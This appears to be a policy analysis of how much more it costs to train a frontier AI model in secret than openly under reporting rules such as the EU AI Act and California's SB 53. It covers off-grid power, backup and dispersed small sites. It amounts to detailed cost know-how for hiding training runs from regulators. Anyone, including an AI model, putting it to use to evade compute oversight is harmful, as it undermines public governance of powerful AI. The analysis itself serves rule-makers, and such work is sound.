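# What secret AI training costs compared with openly declared training

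## What the premium measures and what a declared run costs

Covert AI training means deliberately hiding a training run that a law or treaty requires its owner to report. Several governments now regulate the most powerful AI models according to the amount of computation used to train them, and these rules depend on the authorities learning of large runs. Hiding a run adds expense, perhaps because the developer needs a private power supply, spreads equipment over many sites, or accepts months of delay. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, judged the extra cost "economically unpalatable" for now, but expected that developers might pay it if regulation became a bottleneck. The size of the extra cost, and who would still find it worth paying, therefore matter to anyone who writes such rules.

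### Training runs and how to count them

The AI models in this report are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which determine how a program turns an input such as a question into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The computer takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next word, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the errors, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce them. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or word fragments. Developers call this first stage pre-training. They follow it with post-training, which uses further runs to train the model to follow instructions, reason through problems or write code.

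The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. A standard approximation is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four to work out the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and its reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

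Engineers usually measure AI hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-center chips that would give the same performance. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format. At that speed, one chip would need about 32 years to complete 10^24 FLOP, 320 years for 10^25 and 3,200 years for 10^26. Developers therefore use thousands of chips at once, and the power supply and buildings those chips need make a large run hard to hide.

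### Which rules make a developer declare a run

The European Union's AI Act has the plainest duty to declare. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. Developers normally fix the size of a run in advance, so the two weeks can start before the run passes the threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may argue in its notification that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission may also designate a smaller model as risky.

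The duty covers only companies that place a model on the Union market. The Commission reads that phrase broadly, to include a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. But a developer who trains a model elsewhere and keeps it out of the Union entirely has no duty to declare the run to the Commission, so the run is not covert in the sense used here, even if the developer keeps it secret.

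Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including through fines. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission's AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and have it taken off the market. The EU postponed part of the Act in 2026, but the delay concerns "high-risk" applications, whose rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

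California set its threshold ten times higher. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, developers' main duties are to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and the law also sets up channels for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. None of these provisions requires a developer to give notice before a run begins. Declaring a run under SB 53 therefore means publishing and reporting what the law requires for a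 model of that size, and a covert run would be one whose owner passes 10^26 operations without doing so.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes the law's logic: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. In California, SB 53 was still the only binding law of this kind in mid-November 2026. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) points out that two newer acts create credentials and a registry for AI auditors but don't require any developer to be audited. On November 18 the state government recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training and the power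 to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). An outside tester present during training would be much harder to deceive than a reader of published reports, but the recommendations are not yet law.

From October 2023 to January 2025, a US federal order, Executive Order 14110, required developers to report the training run itself if it used more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

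The strictest rules have only been proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. For post-training, including any further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP. Because a limit on computation is hard to check from outside, the treaty would also require any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. The number 16 follows from arithmetic like that above. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and in practice longer, so a single unmonitored group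 could hardly get there in a useful time. The cost of hiding a run depends heavily on whether many such groups could get there by working together.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. There is some movement toward a weaker arrangement, an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported in October that the EU backs an initiative for such a body by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories. Uuk also reported that the United States resists international regulation.

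### What the premium includes

The cost premium is how much more a covert run costs than a declared run that produces an equally good model, as a percentage of the declared run's cost. If a developer could train a model openly for $60 million but would need $90 million to train an equally good one in secret, the premium is 50 percent.

The comparison has to be between equally good models because computation at scattered sites tends to improve a model less per operation than the same computation in one data center. Two runs of 10^25 FLOP can therefore produce models of different quality, and a fair comparison adds the computation that the covert run needs to match the declared one. A ban like the one in the draft treaty complicates the comparison further, because it leaves no lawful way to train above the limit. The covert run is then compared with what the run would have cost in the open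 without the ban, although the owner's real alternative is to give the run up.

Discussions of secrecy often combine spending on extra resources, revenue lost to delay, and the expected penalty for discovery into a single cost. Suppose that hiding the $60 million run takes $30 million in additional power, chips and sites. If hiding it also delays the model by six months, and the model would have earned $20 million a month, the delay costs $120 million in revenue. If the owner has a 20 percent chance of being discovered and would then lose $500 million, the expected penalty, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, is $100 million. The total is $250 million, over four times the price of the run, but only $30 million of it is spent on extra resources.

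Extra resources, lost revenue and the penalty all matter to the owner's decision, but they depend on different things. Extra resources depend on engineering and market prices, and are much the same for anyone who attempts the same run. Lost revenue depends on who the owner is. A military program with no customers loses none, though the delay may still matter to it. The penalty depends on the law and on how well the authorities look. The cost premium here therefore covers only extra resources. The other losses are taken into account in the break-even premium, which is the highest cost premium at which hiding a run is still worth as much to its owner as declaring it or giving it up.

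Nobody has directly measured the cost premium for secrecy, because there is no confirmed case of a secret training run on the scale of the most advanced models. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because public tracking of data centers is incomplete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers with satellite images and permit records, estimated in September 2026 that its public database covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, at 86 sites (*AI data centers*).

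Openly published experiments are also too small to fill the gap. Low-communication training, in which distant sites train one model while exchanging data only occasionally, is the most plausible technical basis for hiding a large run. The largest published run using the leading family of these methods, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Rahman. That is about half the draft treaty's limit and less than a two-hundredth of California's threshold. Every total for a covert frontier run therefore comes from either a model that extrapolates from smaller experiments or an analogy with something else that people have hidden.

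### The annual bill for a declared data center

The cost of open training is much better known. Epoch AI models a typical American data center with 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment, owned and run by one of the large cloud companies. It estimates that the site costs about $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion a year in total. An earlier version of the model gave $10.8 million per megawatt for a smaller site with older servers. Epoch AI assumes that all electricity comes from the grid and says that generating power on site would probably make the facility more expensive.

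Most of the bill is the price of equipment spread over its working life. Epoch AI converts a purchase price into an annual cost by multiplying it by a "capital recovery factor", which covers the asset's wear and the return that investors expect. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. A $100,000 server therefore adds $24,000 to the annual bill.

Epoch AI's description of the model gives no percentages, but one can estimate them from the organization's other figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Switches and management machines also use power, and Epoch AI puts the total for all computing equipment at 1.14 times that of the servers alone. A site with 1 GW of computing equipment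 therefore costs about $26 billion for hardware and $12 billion for everything else. Applying the recovery factors gives annual costs of $6.3 billion and $1.6 billion.

In the model, the equipment draws on average 71 percent of its 1,000 megawatts, cooling and other overhead add 14 percent to that, and a megawatt-hour costs $83.40. Electricity therefore costs about $0.59 billion a year.

| Part of the bill | Cost per year for 1 GW | Approximate share |
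|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $6.3 billion | 73% |
| Buildings, cooling and grid connection | $1.6 billion | 19% |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Site staff | under $0.1 billion | 1% or less |

These parts add up to $8.5 billion, a closer match than the inputs justify, since the sum leaves out maintenance and taxes. The shares are more reliable than the total. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a 1 GW campus at about $41 billion, with two-thirds for computing equipment and one-third for property and power infrastructure. With the same recovery factors, these come to about $6.6 billion and $1.8 billion a year, respectively, which are nearly the same shares.

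As a rough ceiling, 500 staff at $150,000 each would cost $75 million a year, less than 1 percent of the bill, and the investment firm Bernstein also considers labor negligible, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. This figure covers only the people who run the site, not the researchers who design the model, whom a secret project needs as much as an open one does. Leaving the researchers' pay out of the declared cost makes any premium look somewhat larger as a percentage than it would against the project's whole budget.

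The results depend heavily on how long the equipment lasts and on the price and use of electricity. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if the owner replaces the hardware after three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects an annual power bill of $1.3 billion for 1 GW of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, with hardware depreciation six times as high, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Bernstein, using a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly double Epoch AI's, also arrives at $1.3 billion. With that figure in Epoch AI's model, electricity would make up about 14 percent of the bill instead of 7, and hardware would still be the largest cost.

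### From the annual bill to the cost of a run

One formula links the bill to the work that it pays for:

**cost per unit of useful computation = (chips + facility + electricity + staff) / (utilization × training efficiency factor)**

The top line is the annual cost of a given amount of hardware, where "chips" means all the computing equipment. Epoch AI's model site uses Nvidia racks with 72 chips each. A rack draws about 150 kilowatts, including about 1.2 kilowatts per chip and the power for surrounding equipment. A 1 GW site therefore supports about 6,600 racks, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. The top line is therefore roughly $7,800 a year per H100-equivalent.

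Utilization is the share of the hardware's maximum possible work that it does over a period. Chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs, so large runs commonly achieve around 40 percent. (The 71 percent in Epoch AI's model is instead the share of its power capacity that the site draws.) The training efficiency factor, which Rahman writes as η, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much computation at scattered sites contributes to training, relative to the same computation in one data center. It is 1 for a declared run in one place. Rahman applies a further discount when limited memory at each site forces the developer to train a smaller model than the amount of computation warrants. A comparison between equally good models has to include that discount.

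For a declared run the formula gives $7,800 / (0.4 × 1), or about $19,500 per chip-year, the work one H100 could do in a year without a pause. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 320 chip-years and so costs about $6 million. A run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs about $60 million, and one at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 costs about $600,000. The whole 1 GW site would finish the California run in less than three days, and a tenth of the site would finish it in under a month.

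These amounts cover only the computation for a single successful run, not salaries, data, or earlier experiments. They also assume that the hardware will be used for other paid work after the run. Estimates for covert runs, including Rahman's, often give the purchase price of the hardware instead, which is several times its cost for one year, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. The owner bears the full purchase price for one secret run only if the chips have to be abandoned afterward.

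The formula also shows why some costs of secrecy matter so much more than others. We can see this by changing one thing at a time in a declared bill of 100, made up of 73 for chips, 19 for the facility, 7 for electricity and 1 for staff.

| Change | Bill | Share of the work that still counts | Cost of the same useful work | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (declared run) | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0% |
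| Electricity price doubles | 107 | 1 | 107 | 7% |
| Facility costs twice as much | 119 | 1 | 119 | 19% |
| Chips cost 50 percent more | 136.5 | 1 | 136.5 | 36.5% |
| Utilization falls from 40 to 30 percent | 100 | 0.75 | 133 | 33% |
| Training efficiency factor falls to 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 100% |
| Electricity doubles and the factor falls to 0.5 | 107 | 0.5 | 214 | 114% |

A more expensive input raises the total cost only in proportion to its share of the bill. A loss of efficiency raises spending on every input, including those whose prices have not changed. An owner who loses half of the computation, for example, must run the equipment for twice as long or use twice as much of it, which doubles the whole bill. The two effects compound. In the last row, the more expensive electricity adds 14 to the cost instead of 7, because the owner has to buy twice as much of it. On these shares,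 tripling the electricity price raises the total by about 14 percent, as does a fall in the training efficiency factor from 1 to 0.88.

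## The cost of generating power away from the grid

Electricity makes up about 7 percent of the annual cost of a declared data center on the grid. A secret site may have to generate its own power, and most published estimates put the cost of on-site generation above the grid price. The gap depends mainly on how large the site is and which costs each estimate includes.

A grid connection makes a large site known to outsiders. Supply and demand on a grid must match from second to second, so a utility has to study a big new customer before connecting it. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes these engineering studies as a routine step for every large data center. In Texas, a 2025 state law also makes customers above 75 megawatts (MW) give operating information to both their utility and the grid operator, according to *On-Site Power Generation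 Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers* (2026), a white paper from COMPASS, a research consortium at the University of Texas at Austin. An owner who wants to avoid questions about a site's purpose therefore has a reason not to connect to the grid.

The costs below apply to an owner who wants to keep the site itself secret. A developer who does an undeclared run in a data center that the authorities already know about can keep buying from the grid and pays nothing extra for power.

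A site that leaves the grid can still be detected. Gas generators need fuel deliveries and air permits, and they show up in satellite images. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas, who runs the energy project tracking company Cleanview, used permits, company filings and satellite images to trace 59 American data centers that plan to generate their own power. The air permits often listed the exact turbine models that developers had left out of their press releases.

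### Behind the meter and off the grid

People in the industry often use "behind-the-meter" and "off-grid" as synonyms, but the two arrangements have different costs. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) explain in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that the meter sits where a site's wires meet the grid's, and that everything on the customer's side is behind it, including any generators. A behind-the-meter site may still import power, export it, or both. One of their examples is a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of its own generators and a connection that can import 250 MW. If all the generators failed, it would have to shed at least 750 MW of load or find another source of power.

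An off-grid site has no working connection to the grid. A connected site is "islanded" while its breaker to the grid is open and it runs on its own generators.

Most published cost estimates are for behind-the-meter sites, many of which keep a grid connection as backup or expect to get one within a few years. A covert site with no grid connection lacks that backup, so its owner has to buy spare generators or accept more outages.

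### What $10 more per megawatt-hour adds to the bill

Every extra $10 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in the price of power adds about 1 percent to the total annual cost of computing equipment. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, model training sites whose servers draw, on average, 86 percent of their peak power. Adding Epoch AI's allowance of 14 percent for cooling and other overhead, each megawatt of computing equipment uses about 8,600 MWh a year. The extra $10 per MWh therefore comes to $86,000 a year, compared with a total annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt.

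Doubling a grid price of $92 per MWh therefore adds a little over 9 percent to the cost of a run. If equipment draws less power, averaging 71 percent of capacity as Epoch AI assumes, the increase is just under 8 percent.

### The generators and their prices

The most popular machines for new on-site plants are gas engines and aeroderivative turbines. Gas engines work like car engines but are much larger, and most produce 2.5 to 20 MW. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, and typically produce 25 to 60 MW. Both are fairly quick to install, but for the same output they use more fuel than a combined-cycle plant, which uses the heat of a gas turbine's exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Pandey and colleagues put the efficiency of the best combined-cycle plants above 60 percent.

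Fuel cells convert gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they produce little noise or air pollution. Solar panels need no fuel, but a data center that relies on them also needs batteries for nights and cloudy days.

The table combines two studies of these options by RaboResearch, the research arm of the Dutch bank Rabobank. *The sprint* (2026) gives purchase prices and delivery times, and *The marathon* (2026) shows how the cost per MWh changes with the number of years a plant runs. The purchase price of aeroderivative turbines comes instead from Pandey and colleagues.

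| Technology | Purchase price per kilowatt | Order to operation | Cost per MWh over 5 years | Cost per MWh over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engines | $1,700–2,000 | 12–24 months | $107 | $74–84 at best |
| Aeroderivative turbines | $1,700–2,000 | 12–36 months | $106 | $74–84 at best |
| Combined-cycle plant | $2,300–2,500 | 36–84 months | $101 | $55 |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | from 3 months | not given | not given |
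| Solar panels without batteries | $1,150–1,600 | 18–36 months | not given | $49 |

RaboResearch calculates the figures in the last two columns by dividing the owner's total spending up to a given year by the total electricity produced up to then. The purchase price adds a lot to the figure at first and less as output accumulates. Engines and aeroderivative turbines need major rebuilds about once a decade. The cost of their power falls to around $80 by the ninth year, rises to around $100 with the rebuild, and then starts to fall again. The cost of power from combined-cycle plants keeps falling without these jumps, to about $50 by the thirtieth year.

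The long-run figures matter little for a covert run, which may need power for only a year or two. By the same method, engines that cost $1,850 per kilowatt and run at 85 percent of capacity add about $50 per MWh to the price of power if their cost is spread over five years, but $124 if it is spread over two. A developer who bought the engines and abandoned them after two years would pay roughly $180 per MWh instead of $107, which adds another 7 percent or so to the total bill. Reselling the engines, or renting them instead of buying, would avoid most of that increase. The AI company xAI, for example, rented turbines for its Colossus data center in Memphis.

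### What goes into the price of on-site power

*The sprint* puts the cost of behind-the-meter gas power at $100 to $165 per MWh, compared with $90 to $95 for grid power. RaboResearch publishes its main assumptions, so readers can recalculate much of the figure for a typical engine plant.

If the owner spreads the capital cost of $1,850 per kilowatt over ten years and wants a 10 percent return, each kilowatt costs about $300 a year. At 85 percent of capacity, it produces 7.4 MWh a year, so capital comes to $40 per MWh.

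**Spare capacity.** Engines break down and need servicing, so RaboResearch assumes that developers install 40 to 65 percent more capacity than they need. The spare machines add $16 to $26 per MWh.

An engine burns 8,000 to 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour. With gas at $4.00 to $4.50 per million Btu, fuel costs around $36 per megawatt-hour.

**Maintenance.** The items so far add up to between $92 and $102 before maintenance, and engines need a lot of it. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 2 GW plant needs about 500 engines of 5 MW each. If each engine needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, the staff will perform more than 2,000 services a year.

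The sum is near the bottom of RaboResearch's range. The top may be so much higher partly because RaboResearch also drew on prices for "peaker" plants ($149 to $251 per MWh), which run only when demand is high and so have few hours in which to recover their cost. A training site runs almost all the time, so the lower half of the range probably fits it better.

As a separate check, Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid data center costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At the same 10 percent return over ten years, that comes to $95 per MWh. Adding $36 for fuel gives about $130 before maintenance. The plant would add 13 percent to the roughly $38 billion cost of building the rest of the data center.

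### Why the published estimates differ

Other estimates range from $61 to over $300 per MWh. The table compares each with a grid price of $92 and applies the rule of 1 percent per $10.

| Estimate | Type of supply | Cost per MWh | Change in total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | 627 MW combined-cycle plant, no backup | $61 | −3% |
| RaboResearch, *The marathon* | Gas, first five years | $101–107 | +1% to 2% |
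| RaboResearch, *The sprint* | Gas, ten years, with spare capacity | $100–165 | +1% to 7% |
| Curcio | Combined-cycle plant, complete site | $114 | +2% |
| Modo Energy | Gas engines | $125 | +3% |
| S&P Global | Solar with batteries, West Texas | $130 | +4% |
| Newkirk and colleagues | Off-grid gas with diesel backup, 10–20 MW | $250–300 | +16% to 21% |
| Newkirk and colleagues | Off-grid solar with batteries, West Texas | $270–330 | +18% to 24% |

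The lowest figure, from S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026), is for a hypothetical data center in West Texas that runs on a single combined-cycle plant. It covers the plant, its fuel and its upkeep over 20 years, but not backup power. Such omissions can be large. In the model in Curcio's *Beyond the Grid* (2026), a combined-cycle plant generates electricity for $47 per MWh, but the power costs about $114 once everything the site needs is included. Those needs include standby charges, which a utility collects for staying ready to supply a customer whose own plant fails. Grid power costs $92 in the same model, and that price already reflects the extra demand from data centers. Curcio compared nine on-site technologies and concluded that none of them beats a grid connection.

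COMPASS argues instead that on-site generation can cut operating costs because the customer avoids paying for transmission and distribution. But the white paper gives an average industrial price of only $66 per MWh in Texas, and every gas estimate in the table is higher except S&P Global's, the only one that excludes backup. Grid prices vary enough by location to change the result elsewhere. Newkirk and colleagues use $55 per MWh for Houston and $185 for southeastern California, where a site could leave the grid at a much smaller premium.

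Different assumptions about the price of gas explain another part of the spread. *The marathon* assumes $3.50 per million Btu and *The sprint* $4.00 to $4.50, while Newkirk and colleagues' plotted example for eastern Colorado uses $7.70. In their model, each extra dollar per million Btu adds about $11.60 per MWh at a small plant, so raising the gas price from $4.25, the middle of *The sprint*'s range, to $7.70 adds about $40 per MWh.

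Plant size affects the cost even more. In the Colorado example, gas power costs about $150 per MWh less at plants of a few hundred megawatts than at the smallest plants. Large plants can use more efficient turbines, and they spread the cost of construction and backup over more electricity. Only the figures for 10 to 20 MW show what power might cost at a small isolated site.

A covert site could well be that small. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs about 13 MW at its peak, by Newkirk and colleagues' figures, and at 40 percent utilization those chips would reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. Power for a run of that size could therefore carry a premium of 16 to 21 percent, but there is good reason to think that estimate too high. Newkirk and colleagues modeled gas turbines but not gas engines. A 13 MW site could use three or four engines of the kind that large projects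 install by the hundred, plus one or two spares, at a price per kilowatt similar to what those projects pay. Its power might then cost closer to Modo Energy's $125, a premium of 3 percent. However, gas may cost more at remote sites than the state averages that Newkirk and colleagues use, which would raise the cost of power.

The two estimates for solar power in West Texas differ by more than a factor of two because they assume different levels of reliability. S&P Global's design has panels with a capacity of 4.3 times the data center's peak load and a ten-hour battery, which is enough for average conditions but not for several cloudy days in a row. Newkirk and colleagues require the site to have full power in at least 99 percent of hours, so the system has to get through the worst stretch of weather in a typical year. They estimate $270 per MWh for a design that delivers direct current from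 the panels to the servers, and $330 for a conventional one that converts it to alternating current and back.

Location matters a great deal because the cost depends on bad weather. Newkirk and colleagues compare a dry site in western Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets almost the same annual sunlight. Solar power costs $210 per MWh at the dry site and $610 at the foggy one. The panels also need a little over 4 acres per megawatt, so S&P Global's 2,705 MW of panels would cover about 11,300 acres (46 square kilometers), an area too large to hide from satellites.

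### What backup costs an isolated site

A power cut leaves the chips idle while the owner keeps paying for them. According to S&P Global, a combined-cycle plant typically loses 2 percent of the year to breakdowns and 7 percent to planned maintenance, or 788 hours altogether. If the chips work only 91 percent of the time, each unit of useful computation costs about 10 percent more. This is equivalent to paying nearly $100 more for every megawatt-hour, so the plant that looks cheapest at $61 could be more expensive than Curcio's complete site at $114. The owner could reduce the loss by scheduling maintenance between runs, since breakdowns alone would add only 2 percent to the cost of computation.

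Spare engines cost less than the outages they prevent. They cost $16 to $26 per MWh, which adds about 2 to 3 percent to the bill. Diesel generators are another option, and Newkirk and colleagues include enough of them in their gas designs to power the whole site.

A training site can also manage with less backup power than most data centers. Commercial operators aim for very high reliability because customers notice every interruption, and RaboResearch puts the requirement for a large cloud facility at 99.99 percent. Training software regularly saves its progress, so a run can resume from the last saved point after a power cut. Thomas gives this as one reason so many of the largest on-site power projects serve training.

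Newkirk and colleagues estimated how much reliability is worth paying for. Raising it from 90 to 99 percent saves computing time worth about $200 per MWh, which is more than the added cost with solar power in every American climate zone except the one around Seattle. (They value an hour of an H100's time at its rental price of $2.40, well above the owner's cost.) The next step, to 99.9 percent, is worth only about a tenth as much, and they found no location where computing time alone would justify going beyond that level. An isolated training site that is down for 1 percent of the year, or 88 hours, may therefore be close to the economic optimum.

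It is less certain that isolated sites can reach even 99 percent availability. Pandey and colleagues report that the American grid has averaged 99.93 percent over the past ten years. Holbrook and colleagues report that developers plan for 99 or 99.9 percent while off the grid and expect to do better once connected. Off-grid sites have a short and mixed record so far. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that a site in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July and had to run on diesel generators, and that a much larger site in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment.

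An isolated site also has to handle sudden changes in demand. Thousands of chips in a training run start and stop calculating together, and COMPASS shows measurements from one run in which demand swung by up to 60 percent within a short time. Many generators help absorb such swings on a large grid, but an isolated plant usually needs batteries because engines and turbines cannot react fast enough. Thomas reports that xAI has bought about $430 million of batteries for Colossus, and Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries* (2026) cites a count of 4.9 GW of announced storage at data centers that burn fossil fuels on site. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, passing all the servers' power through equipment that smooths it adds about 6 percent to the cost of electricity. At $125 per MWh, this would add less than $8 per MWh, or under 1 percent of the total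 bill.

### How much of the extra cost is due to secrecy

Many developers with nothing to hide now generate their own power, because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. The 59 projects in Thomas's survey would have about 90 GW of generation, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the United States. Developers announced 92 percent of that 90 GW after the start of 2025. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted 114 GW in 115 projects worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

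These developers pay more for power because the chips earn far more than the electricity costs. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) compares power from gas engines at $125 per MWh with grid power at $66. The difference equals 6 percent of revenue under the computing provider IREN's contract with Microsoft, which brings in $9.7 million per megawatt a year, and 2 percent under deals that bring another provider, Nebius, $20 million to $25 million.

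A covert run earns no such revenue while it is under way, so the relevant comparison is with its costs. The extra $59 per MWh is about 6 percent of Epoch AI's cost estimate of $8.5 million. That is nearly the same as its share of revenue under the IREN contract, because IREN's revenue per megawatt is not much higher than Epoch AI's estimate.

Most of the planned generation does not exist yet. Thomas found only about 2 GW in operation in mid-2026, at four projects, with three-quarters of it at xAI's two Colossus sites. Trouble getting permits is one reason so little is running. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant that would serve Oracle and OpenAI, and Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant in New Jersey. Thomas estimates that 13 GW could be running by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant keeps to its schedule, but only 5 GW if delays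 like these are common. A covert owner who applied for the same permits would face the same delays and would have to go through a public process.

For now, the grid is the right comparison for most declared runs, because the 2 GW of on-site power is small beside the roughly 48 GW of data centers that RaboResearch counted in the main American electricity markets in 2025. That will change if on-site plants supply about a quarter of the capacity that developers add through 2030, as S&P Global forecasts, according to RaboResearch.

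Where a declared run would also use on-site gas, secrecy accounts for much less of the power bill. If the declared site would rely on a grid connection for backup, a covert site of the same size needs spare engines instead, at 2 to 3 percent of the total cost. If the declared site would run off the grid while it waits for a connection, it needs the same spare engines, and secrecy adds almost nothing. Secrecy adds more if the owner has to build small to stay hidden. A small off-grid site that pays $250 to $300 per MWh costs 13 to 18 percent more in total than a large declared site that pays $125, unless small groups of engines prove as cheap to run as large ones.

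## The cost of running many sites instead of one

An owner who builds small sites to stay hidden pays more for things besides power. Every site needs a building, cooling, people to guard and repair it, and a link to the other sites, and some of these cost nearly as much for a small site as for a large one. Splitting a training run between a couple of dozen very large sites adds only a few percent to its cost, but using sites of 1 MW or less can add far more, mostly because of staff and network links.

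### Buildings and cooling

Small data centers cost more to build per megawatt. *How scale and occupancy shape data center and colo economics* (Rogers, 2026) gives average American construction costs of $13 million per megawatt for sites of 1 to 5 MW, $11.7 million for sites of 5 to 20 MW, and $10.3 million for larger sites. The smallest sites cost 26 percent more per megawatt than the largest. Since the facility makes up about 19 percent of the declared bill, building at the smallest size raises the cost of a run by about 5 percent, and building at the middle size raises it by less than 3 percent.

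Location affects the price more than size does. Construction in the United States and Canada now costs between $8.9 million and $23.3 million per megawatt, excluding chips, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Silicon Valley, Chicago and New York are among the most expensive markets, and Texas is among the cheapest. A covert owner has no obvious reason to build in the expensive markets, so location need not add to the premium.

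Unused capacity can be a bigger expense. If a small site uses only 60 percent of its capacity, perhaps because chips arrive slowly, its building cost per megawatt in use is 1.26 / 0.6 = 2.1 times the normal cost, which adds about 21 percent to the total bill. An owner who knows how many chips are coming can avoid most of this by building only what they need.

Engineers measure cooling efficiency by dividing a site's total electricity use by the amount its computing equipment uses. The ratio is 1.14 in Epoch AI's model of a declared site, and ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* lists company averages of 1.08 to 1.18 for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* gives an industry average of 1.5 to 1.7. Size explains only part of the gap, and many of the least efficient sites are old. *Best-in-class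 data center provisioning* (Rahkonen, Lawrence and Ascierto, 2020) reports a 2019 survey in which the average was 1.67 for all sites and 1.51 for those of 20 MW or more.

A covert site with a ratio of 1.5 would use 32 percent more electricity than Epoch AI's model site. This adds a little over 2 percent to the total cost at grid prices, and a little over 4 percent at twice the grid price.

### Technicians and guards

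Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about four employees, to cover nights, weekends and holidays, according to an expert interviewed for KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026). Every site therefore needs a minimum number of staff, but KPMG found that staffing per megawatt falls only modestly as sites grow. One interviewee described a larger saving, saying that people do the same amount of work at 30 MW as at 80 MW. The number of guards depends on the number of posts, and maintenance depends on the number of chillers, generators and other large machines.

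KPMG estimated that an ordinary 30 MW cloud data center costs about $7 million a year to run in Spain and nearly $11 million in Britain, excluding electricity. Computing on that scale costs about $255 million a year at Epoch AI's rate, so staff, maintenance, insurance and property tax come to only 3 or 4 percent of that.

The share grows quickly as sites shrink. Suppose the smallest practical crew is one technician and one guard on duty around the clock, which takes eight employees. ChinaTalk puts the average American salary for a data center operator at a little above $120,000, so the crew costs about $1 million a year.

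| Computing equipment at the site | Declared cost per year | Added by a crew of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | $255 million | 0.4% |
| 5 MW | $43 million | 2% |
| 1 MW | $8.5 million | 12% |
| 100 kilowatts | $0.85 million | 118% |
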